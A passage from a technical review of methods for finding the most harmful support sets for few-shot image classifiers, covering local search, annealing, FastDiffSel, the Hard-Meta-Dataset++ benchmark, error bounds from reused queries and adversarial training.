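For five slots and 400 candidates per slot, this probability is 1/1,996, so about 5 billion of the 400⁵ possible sets would be local worst cases. A typical one would still be extremely harmful, because the lowest of 1,996 random scores falls on average in the lowest 0.05% of all scores. But that 0.05% contains about 5 billion sets, and the search cannot identify the worst of them.

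Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use the same calculation to settle an old disagreement in evolutionary biology. Sewall Wright believed that evolving populations would get stuck on one of many local peaks. Ronald Fisher replied that a peak must be higher than its neighbours in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions grows. Under the random model both were right, because the proportion of sequences that are peaks shrinks as sequences get longer, while the total number of peaks grows exponentially.

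Few-shot classifiers fall somewhere between these two cases. Similar pictures have similar effects, so the scores have some pattern, but the effects do not simply add up. Consider a prototypical network and one snail query that lies at distance 2 from the snail class centre and 5 from the pepper centre. The network correctly labels it a snail. A different snail picture might increase the first distance to 4, and a different pepper picture might reduce the second to 3. Either replacement alone leaves the answer right, but the two together make it wrong. Effects can also overlap. If the new snail picture instead increased the first distance to 6, it would make the answer wrong by itself, and a new pepper picture that reduced the second to 1 would add no further error.

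Pahujani and Krug describe Kauffman's NK model, a standard model in which each score is the sum of many random contributions, each of which depends on k of the L positions. The model covers the whole range from k = 1, where the positions are independent and there is a single peak, to k = L, where the scores are completely random.

Ghafari and colleagues measure the strength of interactions by γ, the correlation between the effects of the same change in two sequences that differ at one other position. Without interactions, the effects are the same and γ is 1. In a broad family of random models where all positions behave alike, the expected number of peaks for a given number of positions and variants depends only on γ, and it rises as γ falls. Small sets of sequences measured in the laboratory fit this reasonably well. In those data, measures of this local kind accounted for 35% to 61% of the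 variation in the number of peaks, against 18% to 38% for measures of overall departure from additivity.

The number of peaks also depends on how the interactions are distributed. Ghafari and colleagues found that it falls sharply if only a small subset of positions interact, even when the average strength of interaction stays the same. The same may happen in a task where two classes look alike and the other three are easy to distinguish, because only the pictures of the two similar classes would interact much. One could estimate γ for support sets by making the same replacement in many pairs of sets that differ in one other slot, which takes four trials per pair.

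### A guarantee when damage overlaps

For one kind of interaction, there is a limit to how bad a stopping point can be. Let f(S) be the damage that a set S of examples does, measured so that an empty set does none. For examples that an attacker adds to clean training data, this could be the number of queries that the model now gets wrong because of them. Two conditions are necessary:

- Damage is *monotone* if adding an example never reduces it.
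- Damage is *submodular* if an example adds no more damage to a larger set than it would to any smaller set contained in it.

Submodular damage has diminishing returns, as when two examples spoil some of the same queries. Under both conditions, any set where no single swap can increase the damage does at least half as much damage as the global worst case. Filmus and Ward trace this result to *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions II* (Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978). The result covers problems with one example per slot, a restriction known as a partition matroid constraint.

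The proof is short, and *Constrained Submodular Maximization via Greedy Local Search* (2017) gives its main steps. Let S be the set where the search stopped, with example sᵢ in slot i, and let O be the global worst case, with oᵢ in slot i. Write S + oᵢ for S with oᵢ added and S − sᵢ for S with sᵢ removed. Then

f(O) − f(S) ≤ Σ [f(S + oᵢ) − f(S)]

≤ Σ [f(S − sᵢ + oᵢ) − f(S − sᵢ)]

≤ Σ [f(S) − f(S − sᵢ)]

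≤ f(S).

The first line holds because adding all of O to S does at least as much damage as O alone, and because the examples in O together add no more than the sum of what each adds separately. The second line holds because oᵢ adds at least as much damage to a smaller set. The third line holds because the search has stopped, so swapping sᵢ for oᵢ does not increase the damage. The last line follows from building S one example at a time. Each example then adds at least as much damage as its removal from the full set would take away, and these contributions add up to f(S). Therefore f(O) is at most twice f(S).

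Suppose accuracy is 80% with clean data and 10% in the global worst case. The greatest possible damage is then 70 points, and the search must stop at an accuracy of 45% or below, which means it does at least half of that damage.

The search can stop at a set that does only half as much harm as the worst one, which is the least harm its guarantee allows. Suppose slot 1 can hold an example that spoils 100 snail queries or one that spoils 100 pepper queries, while slot 2 can hold a harmless example or one that spoils the same 100 snail queries. A search that starts with the snail spoiler in slot 1 and the harmless example in slot 2 stops immediately, having spoiled 100 queries. Changing slot 1 would spoil the pepper queries instead of the snail queries, and changing slot 2 would spoil no additional queries. Making both changes would spoil 200. Filmus and Ward improved the guarantee from one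 half to about 63% by guiding the search with a modified score, which favours sets that would still do well if some of their elements were missing.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to support sets because its proof requires a damage figure for incomplete sets, which a few-shot classifier does not provide. There is also no reason to expect the two conditions to hold. In the example of the snail query at distances 2 and 5, neither replacement did damage without the other, which is the reverse of diminishing returns.

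When examples are harmful only together, the search can stop at a set that does no damage. Suppose an attacker fills nine slots from 900 candidates, and nine particular examples make every answer wrong but any smaller number of them does nothing. This is an extreme form of the threshold effects that poisoned examples can have. Replacing one example then increases the damage only if the set already holds eight of the nine. Only 8,019 of the roughly 10²¹ possible sets do, so from a random start, every candidate in every slot will almost certainly get the same score. The search then makes no replacements and stops after one sweep, at a set that counts as a local worst case because no single replacement does more damage.

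### What a flat curve shows

Agarwal and colleagues chose three sweeps after running a test with ten. They used five-way tasks with ten pictures per class from two benchmarks, CIFAR-FS and FC100, and three classifiers: R2D2 and two versions of MetaOptNet, one with a support vector machine and one with ridge regression. For each combination, they plotted the accuracy after every sweep, averaged over five random tasks. Accuracy dropped sharply at first and changed little after the third sweep. They note that further sweeps can still lower it slightly when there are ten pictures per class.

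This is good evidence that three sweeps capture most of what ten would find. The test is demanding because the search has to choose examples for 50 slots rather than five. However, the small later drops mean that some ten-shot runs may stop after three sweeps before reaching a local worst case, and an average over five tasks can hide a larger drop in one of them.

The flat curve provides almost no evidence about the global worst case. Once a sweep makes no replacement, the next one repeats the same trials and gets the same scores, so accuracy stays constant from then on. In the nine-set example, a search that starts with B1 would stay at 62% forever, even though a set at 12% is only two replacements away.

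A more informative test would be to run the search from many random starts on the same task and compare the final accuracies. If these differed widely, some runs would have stopped short of the global worst case. If they were similar, a much worse set would be less likely, although one might still exist that very few starts reach. Agarwal and colleagues do not describe such a comparison. Proving that a set is the global worst case requires an exhaustive search or an exact method, and exact methods exist mainly for simpler problems, such as some regression analyses.

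When the search has already brought accuracy close to zero, the global worst case cannot be much lower. The run on the snail task reached 2.9%, so no other set could lower accuracy by more than another 2.9 points. With ten pictures per class, the search usually stopped at a higher accuracy, so the global worst case could be much lower.

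## Using fewer trials and escaping a poor stopping point

A search that has stopped at a local worst case can restart from another random set, and the program keeps the most harmful set from all its runs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) uses this method, called random-restart local search, to choose a varied set of rows from a table of zeros and ones.

Restarts can make a large difference. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) compared search methods on 20 optimisation benchmarks, with 1,000 evaluations per run and 20 runs per benchmark. Local search scored 81 on average without restarts and 97 with them, where higher is better. Without restarts, its average on the worst benchmark was 42. The gain may differ for support sets.

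Each restart takes about as long as the original run. For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, ten starts of three sweeps each would take an hour and a half for a one-shot task and more than 21 hours for a ten-shot task. Storing every score would save some of this time by avoiding repeated trials. Three one-shot sweeps take 6,000 trials, so the five runs for which Agarwal and colleagues give counts took 30,000 trials, but these covered only 23,147 different sets. Skipping the 6,853 repeats would save enough trials for a sixth run.

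Shuffling the order of the slots for each run also helps, because the starting picture in the first slot has no effect on the result.

### Replacing two examples at once

Some pictures do harm only in combination, and a search can find them by changing two slots in the same trial. With K classes, one picture per class and M candidates per class, the number of ways to change exactly two pictures is

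K(K − 1)/2 × (M − 1)².

With five classes and 400 candidates, trying every double replacement takes about 1.6 million trials, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary sweep. At the speed of MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, that is 40 hours instead of three minutes. With five pictures per class, there are about 43 million double replacements, which would take 54 days.

A shortlist makes it practical to test double replacements. By the time the search stops, it has scored every replacement of one picture in its final set, and those scores identify the most harmful alternatives for each slot. Testing all combinations of the top 20 alternatives for each of the 10 pairs of slots takes 10 × 20² = 4,000 trials, the same as two ordinary sweeps. In the nine-set example, where the search got stuck at 62%, one alternative per slot is enough, because the most harmful alternatives, A3 and B3, together give 12%.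 But a shortlist will miss a picture that is harmful only in combination with a particular other picture.

Another kind of shortlist allows only swaps between similar items. *Speeding up Local Search for the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) examined the distance between the two points in successful swaps. Late in the search, swaps between distant points rarely helped under one measure of a subset's quality, but they still helped under three others. For support sets, a shortlist of similar pictures could exclude the unusual ones that do the most harm.

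A search can also mix single and double swaps. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (2026) selects a few representative years from a long climate record and randomly chooses how many years to swap at each step, favoring single swaps when the subset is small. Each proposal takes one trial however many examples it changes, so an occasional double swap takes no more trials than a single one.

### Accepting some replacements that raise accuracy

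The climate study also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change in the wrong direction. In a search for harmful sets, that means a replacement that raises accuracy. If accuracy would rise by Δ points, the search accepts the replacement with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. It always accepts replacements that lower accuracy.

To leave the 62% set in the nine-set example, the search could first replace A2 with A3, which raises accuracy by 7 points, and then replace B1 with B3. When the first replacement is proposed, the probability of accepting it is about 50% at a temperature of 10, about 10% at 3, and below 0.1% at 1. The search therefore explores widely at first and, as the temperature falls, behaves almost like an ordinary local search.

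Annealing is guaranteed to find the global optimum only in the limit of an infinitely long run, and only if the moves and the cooling meet certain conditions. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that a finite run has no such guarantee. In practice, annealing does about as well as local search with restarts. On the 20 benchmarks in *Can AI be Easy?*, annealing averaged 98 and local search with restarts averaged 97. Adding restarts to annealing made no difference. Restarts are easier to spread over many machines, because annealing needs each result before it can make the next proposal.

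*Statistical Modeling and Uncertainty Estimation of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) applied annealing to training data, though it looked for subsets that give low error. The procedure randomly adds or removes training points and measures the resulting error. It then trains a second model on the recorded subsets and errors to predict a subset's error. Such a predictor could screen candidates before any real trial.

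Some researchers use annealing to check a greedy result. *Balancing Variety and Sample Size* (2026), which selects planets for the Ariel space telescope to observe, uses it as an independent check that takes more computation. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) starts annealing from the greedy answer and takes close agreement as a sign that the greedy answer is near the best. Agreement is fairly weak evidence, since both methods can miss the same rare set. But if annealing finds a more harmful set, the greedy set is certainly not the most harmful one.

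### Proposing replacements at random

A search can draw a slot and a candidate at random, keep the replacement if it helps, and repeat, instead of going through the candidates in order. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChartAct*, used such a search to shorten a benchmark of 1,440 questions about interactive charts to 300. They wanted expensive models to score about the same on those 300 as on the full benchmark.

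Each subset was judged using stored results from eight cheaper models on all 1,440 questions. A good subset had to match the full benchmark in each model's accuracy, the gaps between models, the spread of difficulty and the mix of chart types. Checking a subset therefore took only arithmetic on those results.

The program began with forward greedy construction, using some randomness to avoid committing too early to a poor path. At each step, it ranked all possible additions and drew one of the top eight, with the best most likely to be drawn. Once it had 300 questions, it repeatedly proposed swapping a random question in the set for a random one outside it, and accepted the swap only if the match strictly improved. It stopped after 25,000 proposals, or earlier if 5,000 in a row failed.

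When a long run of failures triggers the stopping rule, it shows that helpful swaps have become rare, but not that the subset is a local optimum. There are 300 × 1,140 = 342,000 possible swaps. If ten of them would still improve the match, 5,000 random proposals would miss all ten 86% of the time. If 200 would help, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%.

That was enough for the purpose. Huang and colleagues made two versions of the benchmark and chose a subset for each. The eight models' accuracy on the subsets differed from their accuracy on the full versions by at most 0.22 percentage points, and their ranking was the same. However, the same eight models' results guided the search, so the comparison shows that the search met its target, but not that the subsets would match the full versions as closely for other models.

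For a one-shot support set, random proposals have little advantage over a sweep, which can test all 1,995 possible single replacements. Five thousand random proposals would take two and a half times as many trials and, if only one replacement were harmful, would still miss it 8% of the time. Random proposals make more sense when the budget is too small for a full sweep, as in the fine-tuning problem, because they would spread the trials across all nine slots instead of only the first.

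### FastDiffSel

All of these methods still need a trial for every set they consider. Basu and colleagues designed FastDiffSel to avoid most of those trials by calculating, for the whole pool at once, which pictures are likely to do harm. It works as follows:

1. Give every picture in the pool a random starting weight.
2. For each class, calculate a weighted average of the pictures' features, c = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of picture i and fᵢ is its list of features.
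3. Use these averages as the class centres of a prototypical network and calculate the loss on the query set.
4. Calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and move all the weights one large step in the direction that raises it.
5. Shrink the weights in each class until their sizes add up to no more than k, the number of pictures wanted from that class.
6. Select the k pictures with the highest weights in each class.

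A short calculation shows which pictures gain the most weight in step 4. Let g be the gradient of the query loss with respect to the class centre, which points in the direction where moving the centre raises the loss fastest. The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is then

g · (fᵢ − c) / Σ wᵢ.

The step therefore favours pictures whose features lie furthest from the class centre in the harmful direction. Basu and colleagues tried step sizes up to 500 and found that 200 gave the most difficult tasks. Such a large step may work because dividing by the sum of the weights makes the derivatives small when the pool is large.

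Step 5 is a projection, which finds the nearest weights that meet the limit. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight in the class and sets a weight to zero if nothing is left. The real requirement is that exactly k weights equal one and the rest equal zero. Imposing that directly is NP-hard, so the projection is a workable substitute. The subtraction never reverses the order of two weights, so it affects the final choice only if fewer than k weights stay above zero.

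FastDiffSel thus rates each picture separately, at a point where every class centre is an average over the whole pool, so it ignores how the chosen pictures will interact. This matters less for a prototypical network than for many other models, because the network averages the support pictures. Five pictures that all lie far out in the same direction will together move the centre far in that direction. They may look nearly alike, but a harmful set, unlike a helpful one, does not need to be varied.

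### Comparing FastDiffSel with the replacement search

Basu and colleagues compared the two methods on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark of ten image collections. They took 50 five-way five-shot tasks from each collection and gave both methods the same query sets. The classifier was a prototypical network built on a vision transformer, an image model much larger than the networks Agarwal and colleagues used.

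The two methods found sets that gave similarly low average accuracy on every collection. The replacement search took between 20 and 200 minutes per task, and FastDiffSel was at least 20 times faster, with the greatest gains on the largest pools. Twenty times is a modest gain given that one gradient step replaces thousands of trials. Most of FastDiffSel's remaining time probably goes to work that both methods need, such as computing the features of every picture in the pool.

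The comparison is imperfect because Basu and colleagues describe the replacement search as maximising the query loss, whereas the original minimises accuracy. The two measures usually agree. Across 600 tasks from each of two image collections, they found a rank correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and the inverse of the loss. But a search that targets accuracy directly might have found somewhat more harmful sets.

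Similar averages also don't show that either method came close to the global worst case. A natural next step would be to start a replacement search from FastDiffSel's set. As in k-medoids clustering, a good starting set might make most of the early replacements unnecessary, and the search would still test the pictures' combined effect.

Agarwal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about weights two years earlier. In a footnote, they report that replacing examples was "faster and more efficient" than a continuous relaxation with weights and sparsity constraints. They give no details of that relaxation, so we can't tell exactly why it did worse, but several differences could explain it.

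- **The classifier.** FastDiffSel calculates gradients through a simple average. Most of the classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues studied adapt in more complicated ways. MetaOptNet-SVM, for example, solves an optimisation problem for every support set, and a gradient has to pass through the solution.
- **The number of steps.** FastDiffSel takes one gradient step. A relaxation that repeats the calculation until the weights settle would take many times longer.
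- **The cost of a trial.** A one-shot sweep took Agarwal and colleagues about three minutes, so a faster method had little time to save. Basu and colleagues' larger model and pools made each search far more expensive.
- **The size of the support set.** The gradient describes small changes from an average over hundreds of pictures. A single picture can be very far from that average, so the approximation is likely to be worse with one picture per class than with five.

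The two results are therefore compatible. Weights work well when the classifier is a simple average and the pool is large, and Basu and colleagues' comparison doesn't extend to searches aimed at other kinds of classifier.

### A benchmark of difficult tasks

Basu and colleagues used FastDiffSel to build Hard-Meta-Dataset++, a benchmark of 2,400 difficult tasks. It has 200 tasks from each of 12 image collections: nine of the ten in Meta-Dataset, plus ORBIT, CURE-OR and ObjectNet. ORBIT consists of phone videos recorded by people who are blind or have low vision. CURE-OR and ObjectNet show objects from varied viewpoints.

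The team selected all the tasks with one classifier, but the harm carried over to the many other models tested. On the Meta-Dataset part, accuracy was consistently at least 20 to 25 points lower than on random tasks. The size of the drop depended on how a model adapted to the task. One large vision transformer lost about 20 points when it used class centres and about 30 when it adjusted all its weights. Extra meta-training didn't remove the drop.

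The image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, ranked only sixth on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks, but with fine-tuning it had the highest accuracy of any method on the difficult ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that training on images and text together may make a model more robust. Another possible reason is that FastDiffSel selected the difficult tasks by searching for low accuracy in a different model, one trained on images alone, and CLIP may have different weaknesses. Running the selection against CLIP would help to separate the two explanations.

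The collections with labelled image properties give some evidence of what makes a support set harmful. In CURE-OR, when the query images showed objects from the front or back, the difficult support sets contained far more side views than the easy ones. In ORBIT, difficult support sets differed more from their query sets than easy ones did in problems such as blur, poor framing and hidden objects.

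Basu and colleagues then tested this explanation by building mismatched tasks by hand, without FastDiffSel. When every query picture contained a single object and every support picture contained more than three, average accuracy was lower than when the support pictures had only one or two objects. Mismatches in viewpoint, clutter and image quality also lowered accuracy. A mismatch is therefore enough to reduce accuracy, though these tests don't show how much of the 20-to-25-point drop it accounts for.

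*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) later built difficult tasks from this kind of mismatch. Its method, FewSTAB, gives each class in the support set a misleading feature, such as water in the picture of a lion. It then picks lion queries without water, some of which contain the misleading features of other classes. FewSTAB picks pictures by their features, so it doesn't need to search over support sets, but it can find only failures involving features on its list.

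The Hard-Meta-Dataset++ scores are for models from 2022 and earlier. Newer methods may do better or worse, and testing them on random support sets would not show which. For instance, *LAMP* (2026), which presents a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, drew ten new four-shot support sets on each of two benchmarks and found that the method's gains persisted. This is good evidence that the method helps on average, but not that it helps on the hardest support sets.

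### Gradients to propose, exact calculation to decide

FastDiffSel never checks whether its final choice is more harmful than the alternatives. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) combine a gradient with a check after every swap. They look for a small, representative subset of the training data rather than a harmful one, so that a model trained on the subset behaves like one trained on all the data.

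Each training example pushes the model's weights in a direction given by the gradient of its loss. Inane and colleagues average these gradients over the subset and over the full data, and take the squared distance between the two averages. They add up this distance over a training run on the full data to get the mismatch they want to make small.

With 45,000 examples and a subset of 4,500, there are about 182 million possible swaps. Their method, swap descent, tests only one at a time. It gives each example i a score sᵢ, which measures how closely its gradient points in the direction of the subset's current error. It then proposes to drop the chosen example with the highest score and add the unchosen example with the lowest. For a subset of m examples, replacing i with j changes the mismatch by exactly

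sⱼ − sᵢ + dᵢⱼ/m²,

where dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the two examples' gradients, added up in the same way. The scores alone always make a swap look at least as good as it is, because dᵢⱼ is never negative. The program therefore calculates the full change and accepts the swap only if the mismatch falls. At the first rejection, it stops.

This guarantees that every accepted swap reduces the mismatch and that the search ends. The search may stop before reaching a local optimum, though, because a different swap might still reduce the mismatch. Suppose four examples have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the full average is 0, and the search starts with 3 and 1. The subset's average is 2 and its mismatch is 4. Swap descent replaces 3 with −3, which gives an average of −1 and a mismatch of 1. It next proposes to replace −3 with 3, but that would bring the mismatch back to 4, so it stops.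 Replacing −3 with −1 would have reduced the mismatch to 0.

Selection weights like FastDiffSel's would not help here. If every example in the pool gets the same fractional weight, the weighted average matches the full data with zero mismatch, but the weights don't show which examples to keep.

In tests on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, Inane and colleagues found that models trained on their subsets were about as accurate as those trained on subsets from existing methods. They also tried starting from subsets chosen by other methods. A tenth of CIFAR-10 chosen by one such method, EL2N, gave an accuracy of only 29.7%, compared with 71.7% for a random tenth. Five hundred swaps cut the EL2N subset's mismatch by 16% but raised accuracy to only 32.3%. More swaps might have helped, since 500 can change at most about a ninth of such a subset, but a random start was far better.

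A search for harmful support sets could divide the work the same way. A gradient would rank the 400 candidates for a slot, and the search would run real trials on only the top 20, keeping a replacement only if accuracy fell. A sweep over five slots would then take 100 trials instead of 2,000, plus the gradient computations. An inaccurate ranking could make the search miss a harmful picture, but the real trials would still prevent it from accepting a replacement that raised accuracy. The search would still need one full sweep over all the candidates to confirm that the final set was a local worst case.

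## What the search found in few-shot image classifiers

Agarwal and colleagues ran the replacement search, their Algorithm 1, on six few-shot classifiers and three image benchmarks. Four of the classifiers (prototypical networks, R2D2 and the two versions of MetaOptNet) leave their network unchanged for a new task and only fit a final layer to the network's features. The other two, MAML and Meta-Curvature, adjust all of the network's weights in a few gradient steps.

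CIFAR-FS and FC100 use the same collection of photographs, each 32 pixels square. FC100 divides the classes so that the test classes have less in common with those used in the original training. The third benchmark, miniImageNet, uses photographs 84 pixels square.

Every task had five classes that were not in the classifier's training data. The worst and best accuracies below are means over the 500 one-shot, 100 five-shot and 100 ten-shot tasks that the team searched. The average accuracies come from a separate experiment on 1,000 random tasks, with random support pictures and 50 queries per class instead of 200. The gap between the worst and average accuracies is so large that this difference in tasks hardly matters.

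### Worst, average and best accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent for MetaOptNet-SVM. The last column gives the range of worst-case accuracies across all six classifiers. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Benchmark | Pictures per class | Worst | Average | Best | Worst, all six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.27 | 70.79 | 87.65 | 4.7–6.1 |
| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 14.92 | 83.98 | 93.36 | 9.3–18.3 |
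| CIFAR-FS | 10 | 22.24 | 87.11 | 93.56 | 17.0–32.1 |
| FC100 | 1 | 5.29 | 38.19 | 60.14 | 5.3–7.3 |
| FC100 | 5 | 5.75 | 54.45 | 74.01 | 5.2–7.5 |
| FC100 | 10 | 9.54 | 60.52 | 77.03 | 8.4–12.0 |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 4.82 | 59.03 | 80.38 | 4.5–6.1 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 9.52 | 75.54 | 85.41 | 5.8–12.0 |
| miniImageNet | 10 | 15.93 | 80.16 | 90.63 | 9.7–20.9 |

With one picture per class, the search brought every classifier's accuracy below 8% on every benchmark. Classifiers that adjust the whole network did no better or worse than those that fit only a final layer. Network size also made little difference. MetaOptNet's network is much deeper than the four-layer networks used by MAML and Meta-Curvature, but its accuracy was similarly low.

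More pictures per class raise both the worst and the average accuracy. On CIFAR-FS, the gap between the two for MetaOptNet-SVM is 66 percentage points with one picture per class, 69 with five and 65 with ten. On the other two benchmarks, the gap is wider with ten pictures than with one. Agarwal and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with more support data, and eventually it must, but ten pictures per class are too few to show this.

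The best sets are also informative. On all three benchmarks, MetaOptNet-SVM learned about as much from one well-chosen picture per class as from ten random ones. (The search picked the best sets by their scores, so these figures are probably a few points too high.)

The paper describes the plus-or-minus figures in its tables as standard deviations, but those beside the averages are about 7 to 11 points for MAML and Meta-Curvature and less than 1 point for the other four classifiers. The smaller figures are almost certainly confidence intervals for the mean. Multiplying MetaOptNet-SVM's 0.69 on one-shot CIFAR-FS by √1000 and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 11 points, which matches MAML's. The results for these four classifiers therefore vary no less than those for the other two.

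### Ordinary pictures or faulty ones?

Agarwal and colleagues argue from several kinds of evidence that the search found realistic pictures. If it had found only mislabelled or unrecognisable ones, the remedy would be to clean the data.

The team first looked at the pictures in the harmful sets. In the sets they printed, the labels are correct and most of the pictures look typical of their class. In one CIFAR-FS set, the snail and the bed look normal, while a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale plain seem slightly doubtful. This is somewhat persuasive, but the team knew which sets were harmful and printed only a few. A stronger test would be to mix harmful and harmless sets and ask people who label data to tell them apart.

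They also point out that using ten different pictures per class should dilute the effect of a few outliers, yet the search still succeeds. This rules out a single outlier in each class as the explanation, but a small group of outliers could still explain it, because ten pictures are only 2.5% of the 400 candidates and the search would find such a group if it existed.

The last argument is that the search found many harmful sets. In one run on CIFAR-FS, it tried 3,991 different one-shot sets, and 3,335 of them gave an accuracy below 50%. On miniImageNet, 4,403 of 5,188 sets gave MetaOptNet-SVM an accuracy below 40%. These counts don't show that harmful sets are common, because the search selects for harm. After it visits the first slot, every set it tries contains at least one picture chosen for being damaging, and by the end of the first sweep all but one of the pictures have been chosen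 this way.

The 3,335 sets could all result from just two harmful pictures. Suppose that one particular snail and one particular red pepper together bring accuracy below 50% whatever the other three pictures are. That pair appears in 400³ = 64 million sets, so the search could easily try thousands of them, yet a random draw would contain the pair only once in 160,000 times. One could test this explanation by deleting the chosen pictures from the pool and searching again. If accuracy still fell to 5% after several rounds of this, the harm could not come from a handful of pictures. Agarwal and colleagues don't report such a test.

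The evidence shows that harmful pictures can look like good ones. It doesn't establish whether they are statistically unusual in ways that people don't notice, but this may not matter much to someone who labels five pictures and relies on them.

### Scoring on the queries used for the search

The reported worst accuracy is the selected set's score on the same 1,000 queries that guided the search, so it is partly due to chance. The estimate of this error in the first section, five or six points, assumed a fixed list of sets, but the search uses earlier scores to choose which sets to try next. A limit on the error that holds however the search chooses sets must cover every set it could have tried.

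Hoeffding's inequality provides one. Treat the queries as random pictures of the five classes. For a set chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n queries falls more than ε below its true accuracy is at most exp(−2nε²). With N possible sets, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(N/0.05) / 2n).

For one-shot tasks, N = 400⁵ and n = 1,000, so ε is about 12.8 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, treating each average worst-case figure as the score for one task.

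| Pictures per class | Possible sets | Largest error (points) | Measured worst (%) | Highest true accuracy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹³ | 13 | 5 | 18 | 71 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁵⁴ | 25 | 15 | 40 | 84 |
| 10 | 10⁹⁷ | 34 | 22 | 56 | 87 |

Reusing the queries can't explain the one-shot result. Even with the full allowance, accuracy would be below chance and more than 50 points below average. Chernoff's bound, which accounts for the lower variance of scores near zero, lowers the 18% to about 13%.

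The ten-shot result is less certain. On CIFAR-FS, a gap of about 30 points remains after allowing for error, but the true accuracy isn't guaranteed to be near chance. On FC100, the search lowered MAML's ten-shot accuracy to 10.5%, and adding the bound's 34 points brings it back to the classifier's average of 44%. The true error is probably far smaller than 34 points, because most of the 10⁹⁷ sets resemble one another and the search tries fewer than 60,000 of them, but the bound doesn't prove it.

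To settle the matter, one could run the search on 100 of the 200 queries per class and score only the final set on the other 100. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply to a single set and 500 pictures, which would limit the error in that score to 5.5 points regardless of how many sets the search had tried.

Oldewage and colleagues made this check in their work on altered support pictures. Their main target was Simple CNAPS, a classifier that compares queries with class centres, as a prototypical network does, but also adjusts its network to each task. They altered a fifth of the support pictures, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range, and tuned the changes on one set of queries. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 1.5% on those queries and to 14.8% on new ones. Across ten image collections, accuracy was 5 to 17 points lower on the reused queries than on new ones,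 but the attack still lowered accuracy on new queries by at least 21 points in every collection. Changing thousands of pixels allows much closer tailoring to particular queries than choosing among 400 pictures does, so the error from reusing queries is probably smaller in a replacement search with as many queries.

### Training against the harmful sets

In adversarial training, developers find the inputs that a model handles worst and train it on them. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the idea to support sets. After training classifiers in the usual way, they continued the meta-training with harmful support pictures that the search had found, instead of random ones. They then ran the search again on tasks built from the training classes and on tasks with new classes. The table gives the worst-case accuracy, in per cent.

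| Benchmark | Classifier | Training classes, before | Training classes, after | New classes, before | New classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 13.83 | 46.34 | 6.14 | 6.76 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 77.75 | 90.08 | 5.17 | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-SVM | 9.74 | 93.47 | 5.27 | 4.97 |
| FC100 | R2D2 | 8.95 | 45.01 | 6.13 | 6.44 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 14.27 | 79.67 | 5.44 | 5.47 |
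| FC100 | MetaOptNet-SVM | 18.05 | 90.37 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

The method worked very well on the training classes, where it raised MetaOptNet-SVM's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-FS from under 10% to over 93% and its average accuracy from 92% to 99%. It did not help on new classes, which are the ones few-shot classifiers are meant to handle.

The most likely explanation is that the network learned to handle the training classes specifically. CIFAR-FS has only 64 of them and FC100 has 60. With so few classes, a network can make the features of each so distinct that any picture of a class works as its example, without getting better at classes it has never seen. Training on thousands of classes might produce a more general improvement, but the experiment doesn't test this.

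Two details make the failure harder to interpret. The main text describes the chosen pictures as support examples, but the appendix describes them as "the query data" for updating the model. If the appendix is right, training taught the classifiers to recognise the misleading pictures rather than to learn well when given them as support examples. The search during training must also have differed from the search in the tests. A full three-sweep search takes nine minutes, so running one for even a single task in each of the 60,000 training rounds would take one machine more than a year. Training may have used a smaller pool, but the paper doesn't give its size.

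Pecher and colleagues conclude in their survey that this failure disproves the proposed explanation for the sensitivity and leaves its real cause open. That seems too strong, because the explanation concerns how well a network's features separate the classes, and the training improved the worst case only where it improved that separation. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the features of a training task and a new task in two dimensions. On the training task, adversarial training made each class's cluster tighter and moved the clusters further apart, and accuracy with the worst set rose from 1.8% to 99.4%. On the new task, the clusters separated less, and the worst accuracy rose only from 2.9% to 5.7%.

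Good separation seems to protect a classifier, however it is achieved. MetaOptNet-Ridge is another example. Before any adversarial training, its average accuracy on the CIFAR-FS training classes was 99.2%, and its worst-case accuracy was already 78%.

### The margin theorem

On the new task just mentioned, a linear classifier fitted to all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3%, so the features contained nearly everything needed to tell the classes apart. The difficulty is finding the right boundary from one picture of each class. Agarwal and colleagues give a theorem on how much separation between the classes would make this safe.

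The theorem concerns two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance m from it. The classifier sees one random example of each class and draws its boundary halfway between them. The theorem states that if

m = (d + √(2dt) + 2t)σ

for some t > 0, then with probability at least (1 − e⁻ᵗ)², the error rate is at most Φ(−d − √(2dt) − 2t). Here Φ(−x) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than x standard deviations below its mean.

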